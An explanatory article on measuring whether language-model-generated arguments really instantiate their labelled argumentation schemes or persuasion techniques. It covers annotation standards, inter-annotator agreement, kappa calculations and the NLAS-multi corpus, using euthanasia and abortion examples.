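# Checking that generated arguments use the scheme or persuasion technique they are labelled with

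## What does it mean for an argument to belong to a scheme or technique?

Argumentation theory is the study of how people support claims with reasons in conversation, court and politics. Much of this work is sorting arguments into recurring kinds, such as appeals to experts, comparisons between cases and warnings about consequences. Researchers who study language models use these kinds to build test material. To test whether a model changes its moral views for good reasons, they need many arguments of each kind, and often have another language model write them.

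Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 arguments from expert opinion about euthanasia. She trains a second model on other kinds of argument, tests it on the 100, and reports that it is robust to arguments from expert opinion even though its training data included none. Robustness here means changing a view when an argument warrants it and keeping the view when it does not. She is assuming that the 100 texts are arguments from expert opinion and that the training texts contain no such arguments, but she has only a record of what she asked for. If 30 of the 100 texts argue from consequences, or if half the training texts labelled "consequences" rely on quoted physicians, her result does not measure robustness to an unfamiliar kind of argument.

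### Schemes, techniques and families

An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of defeasible reasoning with typical premises, a conclusion and a set of critical questions. In defeasible reasoning, the premises support the conclusion provisionally, and new information can cancel that support without contradicting any premise. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, trace the patterns back to Aristotle and classify 44 of them. Critical questions are standard questions about the points where an argument of a given kind tends to fail. According to *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), when a respondent asks one, the burden of proof shifts to the proponent, and the argument loses its weight until the proponent answers successfully.

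A persuasion technique is a way of influencing an audience, defined by the means it uses. A writer can flatter readers by praising them, or use social proof by saying that many other people already agree. A technique need not involve an inference. Praise for the reader's moral seriousness, for example, is not a premise for a conclusion about euthanasia. Techniques and schemes are not always clearly distinct, though. Social proof closely resembles the scheme called argument from popular opinion. Persuasion researchers study the fear appeal as a technique, while Rahwan and colleagues, whose 2011 work Walton and Macagno summarise, classify it as a subtype of argument from negative consequences.

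A family is a scheme, a technique or a group of them that a researcher treats as one unit when dividing arguments between training and testing. A held-out family is one she keeps out of training to test generalisation.

The most common schemes have short templates. Those below for consequences, values and analogy follow Walton and Macagno, and the one for cause to effect follows Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*. ICAR, a French linguistics laboratory, describes argument from example as a generalisation from a single case to a whole class. The sentences about euthanasia are made-up illustrations.

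| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Source E is an expert in a domain that contains claim A. E asserts A. | A is true. | A physician who has run hospices for thirty years says that doctors can treat nearly all pain at the end of life, so they can. |
| Consequences | Bringing about A might have good (or bad) consequences. | Someone should (or should not) bring about A. | Legal euthanasia might spare dying patients weeks of pain, so parliament should legalise it. |
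| Values | An agent judges value V positive. If V is positive, it is a reason for the agent to commit to goal G. | V is a reason for the agent to commit to G. | You prize autonomy, which gives you a reason to support a right to choose the time of one's death. |
| Analogy | Case 1 is similar to case 2. A is true in case 1. | A is true in case 2. | Asking for a lethal injection is like refusing life support, and refusing life support is permissible, so asking for the injection is too. |
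| Example | One member of a class has property P. | Members of the class have P. | One hospice patient withdrew her request after better care, so patients who ask for euthanasia withdraw their requests after better care. |
| Cause to effect | Generally, if A occurs, B will (or might) occur. A occurs in this case. | B will (or might) occur in this case. | Wider access to a procedure generally increases its use. This bill widens access, so use will rise. |

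An argument from cause to effect concludes with a prediction, while an argument from consequences concludes with advice. Writers often combine them, as in "The bill will increase the number of deaths, so parliament should reject it." A text that combines two or more schemes or techniques in this way is a compound argument.

The expert-opinion row also has a boundary problem. Walton and Macagno treat argument from expert opinion as a subspecies of argument from position to know, which requires only that the source be well placed to know about the subject. Their example is a passer-by who says that City Hall is two blocks east. Students often call her an expert on the city's streets, but Walton and Macagno disagree unless she is, for example, a cartographer or a city planner. A nurse who describes what she saw on her ward last week is in the passer-by's position, while a professor of palliative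 medicine is an expert. The researcher has to decide, preferably before generating any arguments, whether a family called "expert opinion" includes the nurse.

Whether an argument belongs to a scheme also depends on which list of schemes is used. Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating Argument Schemes*, labelled the arguments in a 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump under two classifications. Clinton had argued for barring people on the terrorist watch list from buying guns: "If you're too dangerous to fly, you are too dangerous to buy a gun." This is correctly labelled as practical reasoning from analogy in Douglas Walton's taxonomy, and as a step from a statement of value to a statement of policy in Jean Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments, which sorts arguments by the form and type of their statements. Goddu (2021) reports a complaint that the notion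 of a scheme has little to no theory behind it, and this lack of theory probably explains some of the trouble trained readers have in agreeing on labels.

### Template, inference and perception

Even with the list settled, a checker could apply three different standards to a text.

The strictest standard, the template standard, requires the text to state every premise and the conclusion in recognisable form. Some corpora are built to meet it. The pipeline in *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) starts from one of eight deductively valid syllogistic schemes, replaces its formulas with sentence patterns, fills in names and predicates, and shuffles the premises. The label is reliable because the text is generated from the scheme. But few people use complete syllogisms when they argue about topics such as euthanasia, and a model that writes freely will not do so either.

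Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, meaning they leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. Under the inference standard, a text still belongs to a scheme if its conclusion depends on that scheme's inference once the reader restores what is missing. "The country's palliative-care physicians oppose euthanasia, so it is wrong" fails the template standard because it doesn't say the physicians have expertise on the question. It passes the inference standard because their opposition supports the conclusion only if they have that expertise. The premise that they do is doubtful, since expertise in pain relief is not obviously expertise in ethics, but the argument still depends on it.

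This standard is risky because a generous reader can restore almost anything. Walton and Macagno discuss a 2010 *Newsweek* passage about Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, which contrasts his liberal talk with his hint that an assassin was on the way to a defector. The passage also calls his methods brutal and compares him with his "hard-nosed mentor", Vladimir Putin. A reader could therefore reconstruct it as a circumstantial ad hominem, an argument that uses someone's inconsistency to attack their credibility. Walton and Macagno instead label it argument from inconsistent commitment, because the passage mainly concerns the inconsistency between Medvedev's ideals and his conduct, and the personal attack is secondary. That seems right, but it is a judgment about emphasis, and another careful reader could disagree.

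Arguments about the same subject can also belong to different schemes. Macagno and colleagues take one causal link, that fever causes fast breathing, and derive five different inferences from it. "He had fever, so he must have breathed fast" reasons from cause to effect. "He is breathing fast, so he might have fever" reasons from the effect to a possible explanation. Both involve the same two events and rest on the same causal claim, but only the first fits the cause-to-effect template.

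Under the perception standard, a text counts as a fear appeal if readers feel afraid, or as flattery if they feel flattered. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, gives the clearest reason to separate this standard from the other two. He imagines an experiment on message length in which participants read a long or a short message and then say how long it seemed. Even if they notice no difference, the messages still differ in length.

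O'Keefe extends the point to variables that look more psychological. If a "strong fear appeal" is defined as a message that arouses a lot of fear, a study of strong fear appeals can show that frightening messages tend to persuade, but not how to write a frightening message. He makes the same complaint about vividness, which some researchers define by whether readers find a message vivid. He recommends defining message variables by intrinsic features of the message, and treating aroused fear or perceived vividness as a possible mediating state, a psychological step between the message and its effect.

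This carries over fairly directly to persuasion techniques. An argument belongs to a scheme if its conclusion depends on the scheme's inference, and a text uses a technique if it contains the means of influence that the technique's definition names. Clumsy praise of the reader is therefore still flattery, even if nobody feels flattered. Readers' feelings are worth measuring in a study of why flattery works, but they don't determine how the text should be labelled.

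O'Keefe's conclusion that a variable defined by intrinsic features needs no manipulation check, the customary test of whether participants noticed the difference between messages, does not carry over to generated arguments. He assumes that an investigator constructs the messages and takes care to include the difference. Nobody has yet done this for 100 texts that a language model has just generated, and a program cannot count schemes the way it counts words, so someone has to read the texts. A reader who applies a written definition to a text is measuring the text, though imperfectly, whereas a participant who reports fear is giving evidence about himself.

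### Weak members are still members

Whether an argument belongs to a scheme does not depend on whether it is a good argument. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) describes evaluation as first finding the scheme that the argument instantiates, then measuring the argument against the standard for that kind, with the critical questions as a guide. For arguments from expert opinion, Walton, Reed and Macagno, in *Argumentation Schemes*, similarly describe the task as judging in specific cases whether an argument is strong, weak or fallacious.

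One argument holds that since mercy leads us to put down a suffering horse, it should also lead doctors to end the life of a suffering patient. The critical questions for analogy are whether the two cases are similar in the stated respects, whether the claim holds in the first case, whether differences between the cases undermine the comparison, and whether another similar case points the opposite way. The horse argument does badly on the third question because a patient, unlike a horse, can ask for death or refuse it. That makes the argument weak, but it is still an argument from analogy. Argument from example is an even clearer case. As ICAR points out, only "some B are P" follows logically from "this B is P", so arguments of this kind normally claim more than their premises establish.

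The distinction matters because a checker can easily reject a weak argument as "not really" an instance of its scheme. The held-out family may then contain only good arguments. Such a set can test whether the model yields when it should, but not the other half of robustness, which is holding firm against bad arguments.

Persuasive force is also a separate matter. In research on the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, a strong argument is by definition one that gives attentive readers mostly favourable thoughts. O'Keefe objects that this doesn't identify which features of the argument produce those thoughts. The definition is also a problem for a study of moral robustness, because a bad argument that won readers over would count as strong.

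### Intended labels, realised labels and how to score them

The intended label of a generated argument is the scheme or technique that someone asked the generator to use. For example, *ArgU* (2023) presents a generator that takes a stance and a scheme as controls. Models trained on 2,990 arguments assigned the scheme labels in its training corpus of 69,428 arguments, so a generator of this kind learns what a scheme name means from labels that are partly estimates.

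The realised label is the scheme or technique that the finished text uses, as determined by a stated checking procedure. The match rate is the share of generated arguments whose realised label is the same as the intended one. If 70 of the 100 euthanasia texts turn out to be arguments from expert opinion, the match rate is 70%. Arguments can miss the intended label because of generic drift, the tendency of generated arguments to use the same general appeals whatever technique the researcher requested.

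The procedure belongs in the definition because different procedures can give different answers. In a verification check, the reader sees the intended label and decides whether the argument fits it. In blind identification, the reader picks a label without seeing the intended one. A compound argument that cites one physician and then dwells on consequences may pass verification as an argument from expert opinion, but a blind reader may label it as an argument from consequences. Blind readers also need a "none of these" option, because some arguments fit no scheme on the list. In Hansen and Walton's study of election arguments, as described by Walton and Macagno, over a third fitted none of the 14 schemes on the original list. In either check, the reader may be a person or a judge, which is a language model that labels arguments or accepts and rejects them.

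When two readers label the same arguments, raw agreement flatters them, because they would agree on some by luck. Kappa corrects for this. In Cohen's version, for two readers, p_o is the share of arguments on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two readers each decide whether 100 texts are arguments from expert opinion. Both say yes to 70 and no to 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each reader saying yes to ten of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each reader said yes 80 times, so by chance both would say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes p_e 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. Since kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, these readers are closer to chance than to perfect agreement,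 even though they agree on 80% of the texts.

Other scores compare labels with a reference that the researcher treats as correct. Precision is the share of arguments with a given label that belong under it. Recall is the share of arguments belonging under that label that were given it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

If the realised labels serve as the reference, the precision of the intended label "expert opinion" is the match rate of that batch. Recall also depends on how many arguments from expert opinion are in the other batches. If all 100 held-out texts were arguments from expert opinion, but another 100 such arguments were in the training set labelled "consequences", precision would be 100% and recall 50%. The model would then have been trained on the family that was supposed to be unseen.

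## How far do trained readers agree on the scheme of an argument?

A match rate depends on the realised labels that readers assign, so it matters how often two careful readers of the same argument choose the same scheme. Four studies have measured this on arguments that people wrote or spoke for their own purposes, not to fit a requested scheme. *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2016) used short persuasive essays, and *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez, 2019) used newspaper editorials. Visser and colleagues used the Clinton–Trump debate. *EthiX* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) used arguments about ethics from Kialo, a website for structured debates.

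| Study | Material | Labels | Readers and training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musi and colleagues, first round | 302 links between a reason and a claim, in 30 essays | 8 schemes and "no argument" | Nine graduate students, three per essay, who read the guidelines but had no training | Fleiss's kappa 0.1 |
| Musi and colleagues, second round | The 10 essays with the lowest first-round agreement | The same | Two non-experts with two hours of training, and one expert | Fleiss's kappa 0.311, up from −0.01 |
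| Lindahl and colleagues | 30 Swedish editorials from 1973 | 30 schemes | Two master's students of linguistics, who practised on three editorials | Same scheme for 9 of 71 shared conclusions |
| Visser and colleagues, Walton's taxonomy | About 51 of the debate's 505 inferences | 60 schemes and a fallback | Two trained analysts with a decision tree | Cohen's kappa 0.723 |
| Visser and colleagues, Wagemans's table | About 52 of the same 505 | 36 types and a fallback | The same two analysts | Cohen's kappa 0.689 |
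| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | 90 of 686 arguments, from 3 of 22 debates | 8 schemes | One of the original annotators, and a PhD student in explainable AI whom they trained | Cohen's kappa 0.523 |

Fleiss's kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to three or more readers. Lindahl and colleagues did not report kappa because each reader chose which passages to label, so the readers had no common list of items.

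### Why the figures differ so much

Musi and colleagues' untrained students agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. All three readers chose the same label for only 30 of the 302 links. When the researchers merged the nine labels into four broad classes, the number of links on which at least two readers agreed rose from 179 to 260, but kappa hardly changed, because broad classes also make agreement by chance more likely. Merging schemes that readers confuse may therefore raise the percentage of agreement without making the labels more reliable.

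Training probably explains part of the rise to 0.311. But Musi and colleagues also rewrote the guidelines and brought in an expert, and they had picked the ten essays with the worst agreement. Essays picked for an extreme score usually score closer to the average the second time, even if nothing else changes.

Lindahl and colleagues set a harder task, since their readers had to find the arguments before naming them. One reader marked 345 arguments and the other 195. They often gave different premises for the same conclusion, and only 20 of the 71 shared conclusions had even one shared premise, so 9 out of 71 is a slightly unfair measure of scheme agreement. But among those 20, the labels matched only three times, even after the researchers had merged the schemes into broader groups. One reader also used "argument from evidence to a hypothesis" 105 times, while the other used it six times.

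Visser and colleagues' analysts had an easier job in one respect. Earlier annotators had already marked every premise and conclusion, so the analysts only had to name the inference. They had also studied argumentation beforehand. Their agreement of 0.723 is the highest of the four results, but it was measured on about 51 arguments. A rough calculation from the published label frequencies gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.85.

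Wagemans's table splits the task into three smaller decisions, which lets the researcher see where readers differ. Kappa was 0.778 for deciding whether a statement concerns fact, value or policy, and 0.851 for deciding whether premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate. For deciding whether the premise is a comment on the conclusion itself, as in "Einstein said so", kappa was only 0.658, although the analysts agreed in 98% of cases. Almost no arguments in the debate were of this type, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Similarly, if nearly every text in a batch of generated arguments really is an argument from expert opinion, kappa can be mediocre even when readers hardly ever disagree, so a researcher should report raw agreement as well.

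The Kialo arguments are closest to the moral arguments needed for robustness studies, and agreement on them was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.523 and a rough interval of 0.41 to 0.64. If both readers used the eight labels about as often as the whole dataset does, they chose the same label for just under 60% of the arguments. Using few labels didn't guarantee agreement, since Song and colleagues, whose work Visser and colleagues summarise, used only three broad schemes on student essays and got kappas from 0.364 to 0.848. One difficulty with Kialo is that 52% of the claims had an unstated conclusion. Readers had to supply it before choosing a label, and they may have supplied different ones.

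### The Argument Scheme Key on an argument about abortion

*Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2018) first reported the 0.723. The analysts had used a decision tree as an informal aid, and the team later turned it into the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys biologists use to identify species. At each step the reader chooses between two descriptions, and the choice leads either to a scheme or to another step.

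Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give a worked example from a Kialo debate on abortion: "Access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people." This is an enthymeme, so they first restore the conclusion that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion. They then go through six questions:

1. Does the argument rely on a source's opinion or character? No. The writer quotes nobody.
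2. Is the conclusion about a course of action? Yes, once the reader has restored it.
3. Does the argument focus on the outcome of that action? Yes, on health and safety.
4. Is the outcome positive? Yes.
5. Does the course of action assist someone else? No.
6. Does it promote a goal? Yes, so this is an argument from positive consequences.

Two of these answers are open to doubt. The second depends on the restored conclusion. A reader who took the sentence as support for a factual claim, such as "legal abortion is safer than illegal abortion", would answer "no" and leave the path. The fifth is odd, because a law that protects pregnant people does seem to assist someone. The question is presumably meant for arguments that ask the audience to help a person in need, but a new reader has to guess that.

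A small change in wording would matter even earlier, at the first question. If the writer had added that a medical association reports the improvement in health, a reader who thinks the argument relies on the association would change the first answer to "yes", and every later question would concern the source. The path would stay the same for a reader who thinks the argument doesn't rely on the association.

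Small disagreements also add up along the path. If two readers independently have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of six questions, they follow the same path to the end only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

None of these studies measured whether the Key improves agreement. The score of 0.723 predates the Key. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues used the Key and got 0.523, but with different arguments and a less experienced second reader, so the lower score doesn't show that the Key reduced agreement. They do blame the Key for low agreement on argument from cause to effect. A reader using the Key reaches that scheme by deciding that the argument "relies on a causal relation", and almost any "if this, then that" reasoning can seem to do so. Agreement was also low on argument from alternatives, apparently because the alternatives in everyday arguments often don't exclude each other.

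One clear use of the Key is to find the question on which readers disagreed, so that the researcher can rewrite it. This requires readers to write down their answers.

### What training changes

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) tracked agreement among readers learning to detect enthymemes, a task related to scheme labelling. Three master's students decided whether tweets about Covid-19 or immigration contained an enthymeme whose unstated part took a political stance. They labelled 156 tweets in four sets and discussed their answers after each set. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

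Three-way alpha on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme at all rose from 0.018 for the first set to 0.454 for the third. The rise reflects both training and better guidelines. The students had practised in between, and the instructions had become stricter. From the second set on, the students had to write out the premises and conclusion and give the scheme. For the third, the researchers also specified which political content counted.

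On the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk point to one student whose work went off topic in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, which suggests fatigue. That explanation doesn't fit their figures very well, because this student agreed with a second student on the same set at a kappa of 0.746, and it was the third who differed from them. We can't tell from agreement scores alone whether the third student was wrong or the other two shared a mistake.

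The main labelling campaign used five readers and 1,482 tweets. Its pooled alpha for the same yes-or-no question was 0.516, but alpha for single batches ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 under the same guidelines. The same three readers labelled all the batches with the highest agreement. They also agreed more closely on a set of 186 tweets that all five readers labelled, so easier tweets probably don't fully explain their higher agreement. A kappa from one pair of trained readers is therefore weak evidence of how well another pair would agree, even when both pairs have had the same training.

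### Persuasion techniques

Agreement on persuasion techniques is also low. Piskorski and colleagues (2023) built the data for SemEval-2023 Task 3, a competition in which programs detect 23 persuasion techniques in news articles in several languages. They reported an alpha of 0.342 for readers' labels before more experienced annotators reconciled them.

This is far below the 0.723 for Walton's schemes, but it doesn't show that techniques are harder to recognise, because the tasks differed. The news readers had to find each passage as well as name the technique, and Lindahl and colleagues' readers likewise had to find the arguments they labelled. Visser and colleagues' analysts labelled inferences that someone else had marked. The techniques also differ in how much judgment they require. Readers can recognise name-calling from the choice of words, but to identify an appeal to authority they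 have to judge how the text uses the authority. A fair comparison would have the same readers label schemes and techniques separately in the same marked passages.

Fear appeals and appeals to popular opinion are on both lists. Visser and colleagues' analysts found 11 fear appeals and 8 appeals to popular opinion in the debate, but the study didn't report agreement for each scheme, so its overall kappa is weak evidence of how well the analysts agreed on these two.

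### Mistakes or overlapping categories?

Low agreement could mean that readers make mistakes, or that the categories overlap and several labels are defensible for the same argument. Mistakes should become rarer with training and disappear when someone points them out, whereas disagreements caused by overlap should be concentrated in particular pairs of labels and persist after training and discussion.

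Musi and colleagues' counts of confused labels suggest that training reduced some disagreements but not others. In the first round, readers often split between a causal label and a part–whole label, which covers generalising from an example. After training, the ratio of these splits to agreed part–whole labels fell by about 60%. Readers had also often split between the causal label and "practical evaluation", where a premise calls something good or bad and the conclusion recommends an action. The ratio of those splits to agreed practical-evaluation labels did not fall, and may have risen. Both comparisons are rough because the second-round counts are small and come from only some of the essays.

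The difference makes sense because some schemes are easier to tell apart than others. An example of a trend is not an effect of the trend, and a teacher can explain that quickly. But one essay argued that certain advertisements have a bad effect on children and that the law should therefore prohibit them. That argument contains both a causal claim and an evaluation that supports a recommendation, so a trained reader could reasonably choose either label.

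Experts run into the same problem. Clinton defended a tax increase partly by saying that the wealthy should pay their fair share. In Visser and colleagues' study, one analyst labelled this practical reasoning (reasoning from a goal to an action) and the other labelled it argument from values. Walton's taxonomy has a subtype named "value-based practical reasoning", but it was not on the analysts' list, and more care would not have helped them choose between the two labels. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report a similar case, in which a debater cites the war on drugs to show that banning abortion won't work. The drug war is both an example of failed prohibition and an analogy for banning abortion.

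Plain mistakes are also easy to find. Musi and colleagues' untrained students tended to assign a scheme to pairs of sentences that contained no argument. The streaks of off-topic answers in Pastor and Oostdijk's training sets also look like mistakes, because the same student did valid work at other times.

Pastor and Oostdijk provide further evidence that disagreement between readers carries information. They trained one model on majority-vote labels and another on probabilities that kept the readers' disagreement. On 149 test tweets, the first model found 60.8% of the enthymemes and the second found 70.6%. But they acknowledge that they also changed the training objective, so the gain may have come from that.

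Mistakes probably explain most of the disagreement among untrained readers, while overlap explains a good part of what remains among trained ones. Two simple additions would test this more directly. A researcher could have the same readers label the same arguments again a month later, since a reader who contradicts himself has probably made a mistake. She could also have readers list every label they would accept before they see anyone else's answer, because earlier answers may influence theirs. Pastor and Oostdijk's validators, who saw the earlier answers, agreed with those answers more often than the original readers agreed among themselves, and the researchers rightly refused to count this as proof that the majority was correct.

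### Grading a generator against a "gold" label

A researcher grading a generator uses the realised label as the reference, or "gold", label, so readers' disagreement about that label limits how informative the grade can be.

Take the estimate that two readers chose the same label for about 59% of the Kialo arguments. Suppose that all the disagreement is error, that both readers are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the seven wrong labels. If each reader is right with probability a, then

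a² + (1 − a)² / 7 = 0.59

which gives an a of about 0.76. A generator that produced the requested scheme every time would then have a measured match rate of only 76% under blind identification by one such reader. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because generated arguments may follow their schemes more openly than Kialo users do, and readers may find them easier to label.

If readers disagree because schemes overlap, the generator and the reader may both be right. A text requested as an analogy that a reader labels as an example may be both, but a single gold label would count it as a failure. Adding readers and taking a majority vote reduces random mistakes, but when schemes overlap it only shows which defensible label is more popular. The researcher needs a rule for handling such texts before she sees the results.

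Overlap between schemes should also affect how she chooses her families. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that annotators often mistook analogies for examples and vice versa. If she trains a model on arguments from example and holds out arguments from analogy, a competent reader would label some of the held-out arguments as arguments from example. She would do better to keep both schemes on the same side of the split, or to hold out only the analogies that several blind readers label as analogies.

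## How often do generated arguments match the scheme that was requested?

The most direct evidence comes from a corpus of arguments that two language models generated and linguists checked individually. In *NLAS-multi*, Ruiz-Dolz, Taverner and colleagues (2024) requested an argument for every combination of 20 of Walton's schemes, 50 topics and two stances (for and against), making 2,000 requests in English and another 2,000 in Spanish. The schemes include analogy, expert opinion, threat, sunk costs and direct ad hominem. The topics include euthanasia, abortion, capital punishment, school uniforms and chemtrails.

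### Writing and checking the NLAS-multi arguments

Each prompt named the scheme, stance and topic, gave the scheme's template, and asked for a structured answer with a separate field for each premise and the conclusion. The researchers first had to revise the templates. Walton's template for argument from position to know begins with a "source s" who is in a position to know about some domain, and GPT-3.5-turbo often copied the "s" into its answer instead of naming a source. Putting the letter in square brackets helped, but the model still sometimes failed to identify what belonged there. The researchers finally rewrote the variables as "[Someone]", "[Domain]" and "[A]", and the model then filled them in.

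The researchers print one of the generated arguments, which defends euthanasia. Its premises are that medical professionals are in a position to know about treatment options for the terminally ill, and that many of them argue that euthanasia is a humane option for patients in unbearable pain. It concludes that euthanasia can be morally justifiable for those patients. The researchers present this as a success, and it meets the inference standard. A strict reader could object that it fails the template standard, which requires the source to assert the same proposition that appears in the conclusion, because the professionals call euthanasia "humane" and the conclusion calls it "morally justifiable".

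Five professional linguists trained in argumentation theory checked the arguments. Four worked on English and two on Spanish, including one who worked on both. They had the definitions of the schemes, knew which scheme the model was supposed to use, and marked each argument valid or not valid. They ignored strength and persuasiveness, so a weak argument could still pass. GPT-4 then had one attempt at every request that GPT-3.5-turbo had failed, with the same prompt design, and the linguists checked those answers too.

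| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was valid | 1,496 (74.8%) | 1,794 (89.7%) |
| GPT-4 repaired the failure | 397 of 504 (78.8%) | 123 of 206 (59.7%) |
| Valid after both attempts | 1,893 (94.7%) | 1,917 (95.9%) |

These figures are easy to misread. They also come from two 2023 models, so they don't estimate what a current model would do.

GPT-4 only received requests that GPT-3.5-turbo had already failed, so the GPT-4 row doesn't show its overall success rate. Those requests were probably harder than average. On the other hand, any second attempt repairs some failures by luck, and GPT-3.5-turbo might have fixed some of its own if it had tried again. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues say they were building a corpus, not comparing models.

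By the linguists' standard, at least 74.8% of the English arguments had the right scheme. The share may be a good deal higher, because "not valid" also covers arguments with the wrong topic or stance. For example, if the request was for an analogy in favour of euthanasia and the model wrote an analogy against it, the argument would count as not valid even though its scheme matched.

The 15-point gap between the languages is odd, since GPT-3.5-turbo presumably learned from far more English than Spanish text. The English readers may have been stricter. Separate pass rates for the linguist who worked in both languages would help show whether they were.

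Finally, the format made the task easier than those robustness researchers usually set. The model had a template to follow and a labelled field for every premise. A model writing a persuasive paragraph about euthanasia has neither, and it can leave premises out, as people do.

### Which schemes failed

Failure rates varied by scheme. In the finished English corpus, seven schemes had between 97 and 100 valid arguments out of 100: example, cause to effect, expert opinion, analogy, best explanation, witness testimony and direct ad hominem. These seven account for only 6 of the 107 English requests that neither model filled, and the other 13 schemes account for 101. An average pass rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any particular family, and a researcher who holds out one family needs that family's rate.

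In Spanish, the scheme "argument from inconsistent commitment" was the main source of failures in both rounds. Its two premises attribute conflicting commitments to someone, and its conclusion is only that the commitments conflict. For example, a model might write that a senator campaigns against euthanasia, that she helped her father obtain it abroad, and that her commitments are therefore inconsistent. It is unclear whether that is an argument for or against euthanasia.

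In the preprint of their paper, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues explain that the linguists counted an argument of this kind as valid only if its *first* commitment agreed with the requested stance. The senator's argument would pass as an argument against euthanasia and fail as an argument for it, and swapping its two premises would reverse both verdicts. The rule was meant to keep near-duplicates out of the corpus, and the researchers say that most of these rejections came from that effort rather than from faulty logic.

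So a large part of the Spanish failure rate comes from a bookkeeping rule. The rule can't explain all the failures, because only 100 of the Spanish requests were for inconsistent commitment. Even if the linguists had rejected all 100 of those arguments in the first round, 106 of the other 1,900 (5.6%) would still have failed.

If a scheme doesn't conclude anything about the topic, a request for that scheme "in favour of euthanasia" is not well defined, and failures will be partly due to the request. Researchers should look for such schemes before generating anything. Direct ad hominem, precedent and threat have the same problem, because their conclusions also don't bear directly on accepting or rejecting the topic. Requests for these schemes can still succeed, since all 100 English ad hominem arguments ended up in the corpus.

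### How rare failures lower kappa

To test the linguists' reliability, the researchers compared readers on 200 arguments in each language. The English readers disagreed on 23 and the Spanish readers on 21, yet kappa was 0.65 in English and only 0.22 in Spanish.

The formula for kappa shows how this happened. The researchers published the number of disagreements but not the full counts, so the counts below are a reconstruction. It assumes two labels per argument and readers who reject about equally often. Under those assumptions, almost no other set of counts fits the published figures.

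| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers accept | 147 | 175 |
| Both readers reject | 30 | 4 |
| Readers disagree | 23 | 21 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.671 | 0.866 |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.22 |

In the Spanish column, one reader rejects 14 of the 200 arguments and the other rejects 15. Two readers who rejected that many at random would both accept an argument with probability 0.93 × 0.925, or about 0.860, and both reject it with probability 0.07 × 0.075, or about 0.005. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.866. The actual readers agreed 89.5% of the time, which is barely better:

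κ = (0.895 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.22

In English, the readers reject about 21% of the arguments, so chance agreement is only 0.671. Kappa is therefore three times as high, even though observed agreement is almost the same.

Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues attribute the low Spanish kappa of 0.22 to the small number of non-valid arguments, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. But the Spanish readers, though they agreed that most arguments were valid, hardly agreed on which ones were not. Of the 25 arguments that at least one Spanish reader rejected in the reconstruction, both rejected only 4. In English, both readers rejected 30 of 53.

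Researchers who only want a clean set of arguments can discard everything that either reader rejects, which removes about an eighth of the Spanish sample. But the Spanish rejections are weak evidence of which schemes the model gets wrong, because most of them are one person's opinion.

Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement low when nearly every item has the same label. On the reconstructed counts, AC1 would be about 0.83 for English and 0.88 for Spanish, which reverses the order of the two languages. Both statistics are valid, but they measure different things. The counts are worth publishing because readers can calculate both statistics from them.

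### An "analogy" about abortion

A pass rate also depends on what readers are willing to accept. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, reprint an argument from the finished NLAS-multi corpus whose label is "analogy". In slightly shortened form it goes:

- Similarity premise: killing another human being is generally wrong.
- Base premise: abortion deliberately ends a developing human being.
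- Conclusion: abortion is wrong.

The template for analogy requires the "similarity premise" to compare two cases. Here it states a general rule instead, and the "base premise" places abortion under that rule. The most natural reading of the argument is that abortion is wrong because it *is* a killing of a human being, not because it *resembles* one.

Walton's catalogue lists this kind of reasoning as argument from verbal classification. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), a system for generating critical questions, describes the scheme as applying a general rule, and the scheme's critical question is whether the case is classified accurately. *DeepA2* (2021), a framework for reconstructing arguments, contains almost the same argument: killing innocent human beings is impermissible, a human embryo is an innocent human being, so killing it is impermissible. The formal version is "every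 F is G, every H is F, so every H is G", which doesn't involve a second case.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) works through an actual analogy on the same topic. The argument is that we allow contraception, which prevents the development of a potential human being, and abortion does the same, so we should allow abortion. This needs the unstated premise that the two cases are alike in the respect that matters, but it doesn't require abortion to be a kind of contraception.

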